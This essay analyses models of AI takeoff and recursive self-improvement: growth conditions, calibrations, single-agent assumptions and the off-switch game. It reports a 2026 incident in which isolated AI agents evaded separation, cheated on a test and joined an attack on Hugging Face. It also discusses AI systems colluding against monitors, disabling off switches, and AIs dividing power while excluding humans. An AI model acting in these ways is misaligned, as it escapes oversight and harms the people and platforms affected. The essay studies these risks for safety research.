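The fifth model drops the assumption that AI helps equally with every part of building an AI system. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only the one that uses 99% of the compute. As this process needs less compute, its share of the total shrinks, so further improvements to it raise overall efficiency less. The condition has to include both the share and the rate at which it shrinks. With the same elasticities as before, the sum starts at 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.01, or about 1.08, so overall efficiency accelerates.

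The acceleration ends and growth starts to slow when the share has fallen to about 95%. By then, overall efficiency has grown a little more than fivefold. As in Thorstad's argument about slow steps, the 1% that AI can't improve limits the total gain, here to 100-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a *growth spurt*. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For example, a program that runs at 50% of its chip's potential speed can get at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

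### Letting revenue buy compute

The earlier models hold compute and data fixed. In the sixth, capability raises economic output, which pays for more of both. Several quantities now accumulate at once, so adding up the loops is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues use a general method from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and others, and arrive at the condition

bc/(1 − a) + y(t + d) + cye/(1 − a) > 1

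The first term represents the loop through research. If a is below 1, this term exceeds 1 exactly when a + bc does. The second term represents spending output on training compute and data, which raise capability directly. Here y is the elasticity of output with respect to capability, and t and d are the elasticities of capability with respect to training compute and data. The third term represents spending output on the compute that research needs, and e measures how strongly research progress responds to that compute.

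In the bottleneck example, b is 0.7, so the first term is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If t is 1, d is 0, e is 0.3 and a 1% rise in capability increases output by 0.1%, the other terms add 0.1 and 0.0375, for a total of about 1.01. Growth accelerates again, although the loop through research is too weak to cause this alone.

Output can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level effect is clearly under way, because a growing AI company can afford more chips and data.

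### A calibration with three numbers

To compare their theory with real AI development, Cunningham and colleagues return to the bottleneck model. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. Acceleration then requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- The return to research is 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year.
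- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 when the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability. A tenfold rise in efficiency then adds about 15 points to the index.
- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The 15% threshold follows from the second number, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

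Their rough estimate of 9% is based on the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in a survey. Over 16 points, that is 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

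Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. Both considerations suggest the true average is below 9% per point, but the most recent points could still have raised productivity by more than the average. If the first eight points had raised it by only 3% each, the last eight would have had to raise it by about 15% each to reach the fourfold gain.

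They stress how uncertain the inputs are and that the model itself may be wrong. The threshold is sensitive to both growth rates. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when the whole process of building a model is counted. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, which would put the rough estimate of 9% above it.

A faster rise in research effort would have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers takes up 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, research effort grows faster than efficiency, and the threshold rises to about 20%. The calibration is more useful for deciding which quantities to measure than for judging whether acceleration has begun.

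### The simplifications that remain

Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single aggregate mainly to make their model tractable. This lets them use historical data on human researchers to calibrate the effect of AI researchers, for whom there is little data. Solow assumed perfect competition for a similar reason. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is accurate only if returns to human and AI research diminish at about the same rate.

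METR has some evidence that people and AI agents differ in how much progress they make as spending rises. Both worked on speeding up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but had almost stopped finding more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest the difference may not be negligible.

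The calibration also leaves out the economic loops, partly for simplicity and partly because the larger ones are slower. The omission is therefore partly a tractability assumption and partly a claim that the loops are negligible over a short period. It is also an early step, since Cunningham and colleagues plan to estimate a version that includes them. Leaving the loops out makes acceleration harder to achieve, so a result below the threshold doesn't rule out acceleration that depends on growing revenue.

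To calculate the return to research from two growth rates, they assume that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. This domain assumption was reasonable for the past, but they don't expect it to hold if RSI changes the pace of progress. The estimate could therefore help detect the start of an acceleration but would be a poor guide to its later course.

Finally, they treat better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, so that capability depends only on efficiency multiplied by compute. There is evidence against this too, as Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which new algorithms don't help at all until there is enough compute to exploit them. If AI researchers made algorithms 1,000 times better with a fixed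 stock of chips, capability would rise 1,000-fold under the original assumption but not at all under the extreme alternative.

Wimsatt includes this among his twelve uses for false models, with two false models marking the ends of a range that contains the real case. The range here is too wide to support a forecast, but it shows what researchers need to measure. Past results may also be misleading, because researchers who expected ever more compute had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs, and they would have a strong reason if the stock of chips were fixed.

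### One number for capability

The calibration uses a single index of capability, even though the fourth model split capability in two. Takeoff models have long relied on a single measure. In 2023, Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. A later review of his short summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, still rated his model the best available.

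Davidson placed all AI systems on one scale, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so making algorithms ten times better counts the same as using ten times more compute. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that going from the first to the second requires 10,000 times more effective compute, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

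Davidson also relaxed his assumptions one at a time.

| Version of Davidson's model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 years |
| Human investment in more detail, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automates part of research and the economy | 5 years |
| Uncertain inputs, with large gaps ruled out when human-level AI is easy to train | 4 years |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

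Adding detail to a model doesn't always bring its estimate closer to the final one. Davidson's simplest version gave 8 years, while the version with bottlenecks gave 12, which is further from his final figure of about three. This happened because he added the factors that slow takeoff before the main one that speeds it up. The final version still ignored delays in training and deploying AI, so he adjusted its results by judgement. The adjustment left the middle estimate at about three years but widened the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

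The main argument for measuring capability with a single number is that capabilities are correlated. Systems trained with more effective compute tend to be better at most tasks, so they rank similarly from one task to another. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Without a single measure, a modeller would need separate data and a separate growth equation for each ability.

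Correlation between capabilities justifies ranking AI systems on one scale, but for a single number to represent several capabilities in a growth forecast, it would have to rise in proportion to each of them. In the example with two kinds of capability, both rise every year, so ranking systems by either one would give the same order, but one becomes infinite while the other levels off at 148.

A measure can also hide progress, which is the reverse of the problem with the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system carries out each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and its successor does so 99.9% of the time. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point, but on a task with 500 steps, the success rate rises from under 1% to 61%. A forecaster who had only the single-step scores could miss a large change in the usefulness of AI.

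Some modellers make weaker claims about the single scale. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, also plots AI progress on one axis, labelled "intelligence", but it describes the axis as an inherently fuzzy concept and presents its graphs as qualitative. Qualitative graphs are enough to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise, but not to predict that takeoff will take three years.

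Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to treating the scale as smooth. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they argue that someone might invent a kind of AI that works far better than deep learning, which would make estimates based on compute irrelevant. They compare this to human evolution from ape-like ancestors, which seems to have produced many new abilities rather suddenly. Splitting capability into narrow and broad wouldn't answer this objection, because either kind could increase suddenly.

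A single number is much better suited to determining whether AI research accelerates than to predicting AI's effects on the world. To study acceleration, a modeller needs only the abilities that help research. The scale of the index does not matter in the calibration, because doubling every score would halve both the threshold and the estimated gain per point. But Davidson notes that although his model can predict when AI could automate 30% of research and development, it cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, which may matter more to people worried about safety.

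### Why de-idealization is not a simple reversal

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue in *Deidealization* that scientists often start with something already simple, such as an equation borrowed from another field. An idealized model is therefore usually not the full truth with some parts removed, which researchers could put back one by one. Takeoff theorists started this way when they adopted Jones's equation. Nobody had a complete model of AI development to simplify, so there is no earlier version to go back to.

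*De-idealization* means replacing a false assumption with a more accurate one. Knuuttila and Morgan divide it into four kinds of work, all of which appear in the models of AI research:

- *Recomposing* means adding omitted factors and adjusting the rest of the model to fit. When Cunningham and colleagues add experimental compute, the elasticity b no longer means quite the same thing, because it depends on how much compute there is.
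- *Reformulating* means changing the mathematics that holds the model together. Once compute and data could accumulate, Cunningham and colleagues needed a new kind of condition. To write it simply, they also assumed that a 1% rise in output raises the yearly additions to compute and data by exactly 1%, so removing one idealization introduced another.
- *Concretizing* means giving an abstract concept a definite content. "Capability" has to become an index score or a time horizon, and each choice leads to a different model.
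- *Situating* means fitting the model to a particular case. The same symbol for output can stand for world GDP or for Anthropic's revenue, but the elasticities will differ.

Reversing an assumption may require a new theory, even when the change sounds easy. The economist Frank Knight imagined a consumer with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Knuuttila and Morgan point out that making this consumer realistic takes more than adding some ignorance. Knight had come to see the consumer as a slot machine with no need to reason, so a modeller would have to add intelligence as well.

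The models by Cunningham and colleagues are easier to change one part at a time than this argument might suggest. Adding bottlenecks doesn't change their condition for acceleration, and a researcher can replace one elasticity without rebuilding everything else. But the six models don't each build on the last. The model with narrow and broad capability leaves out training compute, the one with economic loops goes back to a single capability, and none of the six relaxes all the assumptions together.

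Combining the models could give a result that neither predicts on its own. In the economic example, revenue raised the total from 0.875 to 1.01. If customers pay for broad capability and it levels off, revenue stops growing with progress in AI research. The total then falls back towards 0.875, and the acceleration ends.

### Recognizing a step that never comes

Knuuttila and Morgan cite the philosopher Robert Batterman, who finds something paradoxical in justifying an idealization on the grounds that it will be removed later. Cunningham and colleagues list ten directions for future work and say they are pursuing some of them. Their paper appeared only in September 2026, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not having produced the later models yet, but readers will be able to check for those models in a year or two.

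Some items on Cunningham and colleagues' list of promised work are easier to check than others. Estimating the condition with economic loops requires five further elasticities, which they name, and produces a number above or below 1, so anyone can see whether they have done it. Modeling research taste and vision, another item on the list, is much vaguer, and almost any later paper on AI research could claim to have started on it.

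Comparing successive models also shows which assumptions remain. In 2023 Davidson listed ignoring delays as a limitation of his model. None of the six models from 2026 includes a generation time, and none of the ten planned directions would clearly add one. Ord has shown that a takeoff model can include this delay, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its absence.

Cunningham and colleagues also don't mention political opposition in their plans for future models, even though they warn that it could stop an acceleration altogether. They report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The omission looks like the habit Wimsatt described of adding detail inside a system while neglecting its surroundings.

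The clearest warning sign is that the condition disappears from the stated result. An author may first write "if compute is fixed, progress accelerates" and in later papers write only "progress accelerates", without having built the version where compute varies. The early-step assumption has then become an untested negligibility assumption. A reader can restore the missing condition or test whether the factor is negligible.

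## Treating AI as a single agent

The power-law model describes AI development as if a single agent were improving itself. People who write about what "the AI" will do in a takeoff often simplify in the same way. Three different assumptions go by this name:

- *Single leader*: one project pulls so far ahead that the others no longer matter.
- *Single mind*: the many copies of an AI system share information and aims so completely that they act as one.
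- *Single principal*: one AI works for one person, or for one organization that knows what it wants.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, one company might lead the world while running a million copies of its AI that constantly interfere with each other's work, or five rival companies might each run copies that coordinate perfectly.

| Conclusion | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
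| AI research accelerates on fixed hardware | None of the three, if copies don't duplicate too much work |
| One company or AI system can overpower all others | Single leader, with copies that at least cooperate |
| If one copy turns against its developer, all of them will | Single mind |
| An AI that does what its user wants is safe for everybody | Single principal |

An exponent above 1 implies that capability will grow explosively, but we can't infer from it who will have that capability. It is easy to miss this distinction when moving from the top row to the one below it.

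### Whether one project can pull ahead

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI takeoff would happen in 2008 blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a *local* takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's picture to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invented technologies that others built on.

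Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the right kind of feedback loop. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool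 takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. A project that cuts itself off from that community therefore loses most of the insights it needs.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads tend to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They tend to be small when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when firms buy their inputs from each other. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the farming and industrial transitions.

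Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A computer mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the system that does the inventing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his argument that such a loop should either peter out quickly or explode, because anything in between would require an improbably well-balanced law of diminishing returns.

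Yudkowsky also argued that AI projects have good reason to prevent leaks, since they have different values and each hopes to be first to an enormous prize. Engelbart, by contrast, had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists.

Hanson's argument from the size of the outside community is harder to answer, since one project would have to replace the research of a whole civilization. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky replies that this research effort is smaller than it looks. Most people aren't scientists, most scientists don't work on the problems that matter to a self-improving AI, and those who do spend much of their time learning what others already know. He suspects a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what remains, but presents this as a guess about the efficiency of human research.

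The power law can help locate the disagreement. Suppose two identical projects exchange no information, and one starts six months after the other. The numbers are made up, and k and the starting level both equal 1, as before. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

| Made-up example | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| r = 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
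| r = 1.1 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 57.7 |

A head start matters less over time if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, the same six months eventually become an overwhelming lead. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore follows if growth is singular and projects keep their secrets. Leaks shorten the lag, and if the follower is only ever three months behind, the leader's advantage in year nine drops from 57.7-fold to 9.3-fold. With a one-week lag, the leader is only 21% ahead. Hanson is therefore right about leaks if rivals can copy discoveries quickly compared with the speed of growth. It isn't enough for information to leak as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, because a takeoff might be much faster.

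*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* offers a different reason to doubt a single leader. When many people work on a technology, somebody can usually build a slightly worse version slightly earlier. The Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession partly because so few others were working on flight. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly despite a huge effort, because a chain reaction doesn't work at all until every part is in place. AI also attracts a huge effort, so one project could make a sudden jump only if AI resembled nuclear weapons in this way. This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but a single leader can emerge without one. The growth in the table is perfectly smooth, and one project still pulls ahead when r is 1.1.

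### Many copies as one researcher

A developer that has trained an AI researcher can run as many copies as it has chips for. In Jones's equation, 1,000 copies raise research output by a factor of 1,000^λ, where the exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort.

| λ | Output of 1,000 copies, compared with one | Copies needed for ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 100 |
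| 0.3 | 7.9 | about 2,150 |

A theorist who counts 1,000 copies of an AI as 1,000 times the research (λ = 1) assumes that no effort is lost to duplicated work. This is a natural choice for anyone who pictures the copies as a single mind with 1,000 times the computing power, since such a mind would presumably not run the same experiment twice by accident. But assuming no duplication is different from assuming a single agent. A thousand strangers working on unrelated problems don't duplicate each other's work either, even though they don't act as one agent. The equation has no term for copies with conflicting aims.

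Estimates of λ are based mostly on people, and Yudkowsky argues that people are a poor guide. His example is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a World Team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team's members could communicate only in words, whereas AI systems could have copied the strongest player's skill to every member, or sent one player's full analysis of a position to a hundred others to explore variations. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and he accepts that this weakens the evidence.

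Yudkowsky thinks human science gains remarkably little from extra scientists, and he considers several explanations. If bureaucracy, status and slow communication are to blame, AI copies could avoid much of the loss. But if important discoveries have to build on one another in sequence, or problems are getting harder, he concedes that AI systems would gain about as little from numbers as people do. Copies are also at a disadvantage to human teams because they are likely to start with the same idea when given the same problem, unless something makes them differ. People with different training may try different ideas without any planning.

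In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows that copies of a model can organize large joint projects without being told to, and that some will risk failing their own task to help the group. But these agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, one refused to take part, and most shared an aim only because they were trying to cheat on the same test, so the report doesn't show that copies act as one mind.

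### The representative agent in economics

Economists make a similar simplification. Many macroeconomic models replace a country's households with a *representative agent*, a single imaginary household that earns the whole country's income and decides how much of it to spend. This keeps the mathematics manageable and still lets economists derive the economy's behaviour from a household's choices.

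The economist Alan Kirman attacked the practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that a group of individuals doesn't generally behave like an individual, even if each member is perfectly rational. A representative agent that matches the group's past choices may still respond differently from the group when a policy changes.

In a made-up example, one household spends 90 cents of every extra dollar and another spends 50. A tax that moves $100 from the second household to the first raises total spending by $40. A model with a single representative household would show no change, because the combined income is the same. The simplification would have been harmless if both households had spent the same share of each extra dollar. A representative agent is therefore acceptable under certain conditions, which the economist should state.

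A single-agent model of AI also ignores how compute is divided among companies. If a government limited how many chips any one company could own, and other companies bought the rest, the total stock of compute would stay the same. The power-law model would therefore predict no effect on progress, but the actual effect would depend on how much information the companies shared with each other.

Kirman also points out that a representative agent can prefer one option even though every individual it represents prefers another. This is a reason to be wary of claims about what "the AI industry" wants. If every company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too, the industry may behave like a single agent that wants to go faster.

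### Self-improvement without a single mind

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a limited task, rather than as a single mind. AI research also consists of tasks, so services can gradually automate it and speed up the development of better services. This feedback loop doesn't require any single system to improve itself. If Drexler is right, AI research can accelerate without a unified agent, so the claim that a unified agent will emerge needs support other than accelerating research.

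Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take up Drexler's idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and they argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable alone. In one of their examples, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by asking a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then combining the results.

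Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork of specialized AI systems, mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers buy cheaper specialists, and standard protocols let these specialists find and delegate tasks to one another. But this argument doesn't rule out a single dominant system, because the specialists may all be versions of one underlying model. Tomašev and colleagues list this as an advantage, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims.

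Takeoff is harder to model when several AI agents work together, because capability then belongs to the group rather than to any one system. As a made-up example, suppose a report takes five steps and a general-purpose agent gets each step right 70% of the time. It would complete the whole report 17% of the time. Five specialists that each get their own step right 95% of the time would together complete 77% of reports, but only 51% if each handover between them had a 10% chance of garbling the work. Better communication could therefore raise the success rate from 51% to 77% without any improvement in the agents. Someone who tested each specialist on the whole report would see no progress, and might record none of them as able to complete it.

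Tomašev and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They think that a patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better system for distributing tasks, and that people might not recognize it immediately. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, as well as testing individual models. The hypothesis is still speculative, but it shows that a forecast based on the best single model depends on the further assumption that groups of agents won't be far ahead of that model.

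### One human and one AI

Much AI safety research has studied how one person can get one AI system to do what that person wants. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this *single/single delegation*. A "single" human in their sense can also be an institution, if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger distinguish this case from delegation by one human to several AI systems, several humans to one system, and several humans to several systems.

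Critch and Krueger treat the case of one human and one AI as an early step. They say research might begin there because the case is conceptually simpler and still difficult, but they warn that focusing on it entirely can mislead. Their report also sets out research directions for the more complicated cases. Most early-step assumptions get less follow-up than this, though the more complicated cases still need solutions.

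They expect the simple case to be short-lived, for four reasons. Outsiders will want a share of control over any powerful system. Its creators may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do, and they will have a financial incentive to sell copies. Rival laboratories will also try to reproduce it. So a method that works for one human and one AI would soon lead to a world with many of both.

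A world with several AI developers can go wrong even if none of them makes a mistake that its own tests would catch. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks some key ability. Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes too powerful for people to stop. Neither group built the dangerous system on its own, so neither had tried to make it safe. A takeoff model with one project can't represent this event, because the improvement comes from outside the project.

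Critch and Krueger's historical example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms owned by competing firms interacted and caused one of the most dramatic episodes in the history of financial markets. They also make a case for optimism. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and engineers have run the internet's basic protocols for decades without a formal hierarchy. People may coordinate their use of AI in the same way. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether this will happen, and argue only that it is wise to prepare before a crisis.

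Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why success in the simple case isn't enough. Suppose that every AI system faithfully serves its user. If two users have opposing interests, their AI systems can still end up in conflict, much as two loyal armies can fight a war. Hammond and colleagues separate three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, perhaps because they choose incompatible strategies.
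- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Collusion is a particular problem for safety plans in which one AI system checks another's work, because these plans depend on the two systems not acting as a single agent. A developer who relies on such a plan can't also assume, when estimating research output, that all copies cooperate perfectly, unless there is some reason they would cooperate on research but not on deceiving the developer.

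### Replacing one agent with several

All three assumptions can be tested by replacing the single agent with several that have separate information and aims, and seeing whether the conclusion changes, disappears or stays. Yudkowsky describes something like this as Hanson's method. Whenever somebody assumes a local takeoff, Hanson asks what would happen with many AI systems of roughly equal ability. Yudkowsky doubts that the question is useful because he expects a local takeoff, but he could still use it to find out which of his other conclusions depend on that expectation.

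In the earlier made-up example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, capability becomes infinite in year ten. If the same compute is divided equally among ten projects that share nothing, each project's pace constant falls from 1 to about 0.25, and capability becomes infinite in year 40. If the projects instead share every idea immediately, and duplicate no more work than one large project would, the date returns to year ten. Growth is singular either way, but the date changes by up to 30 years. A forecaster who uses a single-agent model to predict a date therefore needs some evidence about how quickly ideas spread between companies.

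A conclusion drawn from a single-agent model may not hold when developers have separate aims. If one developer controlled all AI research, it could stop for six months to test a worrying system and be delayed only by those six months, so stopping might seem the sensible choice. With two rivals, a company that stops alone falls six months behind the other. In the table of head starts, with r at 1.1, that means a 2.59-fold disadvantage in year five and a 57.7-fold disadvantage in year nine. Each company might then carry on, even if both would prefer that both stop. The single-agent model leaves out both this problem and the growing disadvantage of stopping alone as growth accelerates.

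Some conclusions about a single AI also hold for several, but only with further argument. In an online essay about why a superintelligent AI might kill people, So8res argues that humanity would be a threat to it, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. A reader objected that "the AI" in the essay seems to be a single system in charge of the world, which the reader thought unlikely. Another replied that several AI systems could agree to divide the world's resources and leave humans out of the negotiations. A third compared the systems to colonial powers, which constantly fought each other but still conquered other peoples, so to the humans who lost, several AIs would look much like one.

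The reply preserves the conclusion by adding the assumption that AI systems will find it easier to make deals with one another than with people. The objector saw no reason to assume this, since bargaining is hard for any parties who can't trust each other, and people might have capable AI systems on their side. So the danger may remain without a single AI, but it then depends on which parties can make and keep agreements with each other.

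## Holding an agent's capability fixed

Arguments about takeoff often draw on theories of how a rational agent would behave, for instance whether it would let people switch it off. Many of these theories assume that the agent's abilities and beliefs never change. Others assume an ideal agent that always makes the best possible choice or has unlimited computing power. Neither assumption fits a takeoff, in which capability grows enormously but is never unlimited.

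### The off-switch game

A machine with a goal usually has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would still leave its off switch alone.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The action has a value U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot aims to maximize value for the human but has only a probability distribution over U, while the human knows U.

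Suppose the human always decides correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so by waiting the robot keeps the possible benefits and avoids the possible harm. If the robot's best guess is that the action is good, its gain from waiting is

gain = (probability that U is negative) × (average harm when U is negative)

This is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be harmful, so the robot defers even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

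As a made-up example, suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The action is then harmful with a probability of 15.9%, and the average harm in those cases is 0.525, so waiting gains 0.083.

| Standard deviation | Chance of harm | Gain from waiting | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 1 in 14 |
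| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 1 in 238 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 1 in 560,000 |

In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision with the same probability in every case. A robot with a standard deviation of 0.25 should bypass anyone who makes more than one mistake in 560,000 decisions, which is practically everyone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error too, but assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. They give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Unlike the toddler, the car can determine what it should do, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also prove that a robot that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never errs.

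The robot's uncertainty is set at the start and doesn't change during the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by adding an opening move in which Nature picks the action's value from a probability distribution. A more capable robot might reduce its uncertainty by watching people or reading their writing. If each observation gave it as much information as it had at the start, three observations would halve the standard deviation and fifteen would cut it to a quarter. If its best guess stayed at 1, it would move from the top row of the table to the bottom one without its goal changing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

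Losing the incentive to defer does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, because the chance of a harmful action shrinks at the same time. It is more worrying if the robot becomes confident but is wrong. Suppose it starts out believing that what people value is the same as what they approve of while somebody is watching. More data would then make it more confident about the wrong quantity, and it would stop deferring when it still needed correction.

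Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their result is best read as covering only robots that are uncertain about human values and supervised by competent people. Those conditions might continue to hold during a takeoff, since a robot can learn a great deal of physics without learning what people want, but anyone who applies the result to a takeoff has to argue that they will.

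### Growth data from minds that stayed the same

Economists estimate the returns to research from data on people, whose brains hardly changed over the period covered. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers this a serious problem for extrapolating from economic history. People gained from agriculture, science and computers, but they couldn't use those gains to build larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms of thought, as an AI could. He argues that we should therefore expect an AI's growth curve to be sharply above the human one. The problem is similar to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which a relationship estimated under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

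Yudkowsky explains the alternatives using k, the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to in a nuclear chain reaction. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. He compares a reaction with k below 1, which dies out, to an AI whose improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. With 1,000 made-up units of work, the first gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing.

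On an intermediate view, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, running minds on silicon instead of carbon is no reason to expect anything different. Yudkowsky attributes this reply to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it as a fair summary. Growth could still speed up dramatically. In a 1998 model by Hanson, computers can do the work of skilled people, and the economy doubles in a matter of months. Growth accelerates in the model because there are more workers, and as Yudkowsky points out, none of them is smarter than an existing human.

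The disagreement is easier to locate in Jones's research equation. If the number of researchers stays constant and a 1% rise in technology makes each of them θ% more able, the exponent r is 1 − β + λθ. The same made-up values as before (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, and k and A both starting at 1) give the following results.

| Improvement in researchers, θ | Exponent r | Level in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged minds) | 0.5 | 36 |
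| 0.5 | 0.8 | 243 |
| 1 | 1.1 | infinite |

If Yudkowsky is right about the history, the data come entirely from the top row. They can help estimate λ and β but contain no information about θ, so they can't rule out either of the other rows. However, his argument doesn't establish the bottom row, because his claims about brains don't show that θ is large. Growth becomes singular only if θ is above β/λ, which is 0.83 here. A smaller θ gives growth that is faster than the historical kind but still slower than exponential.

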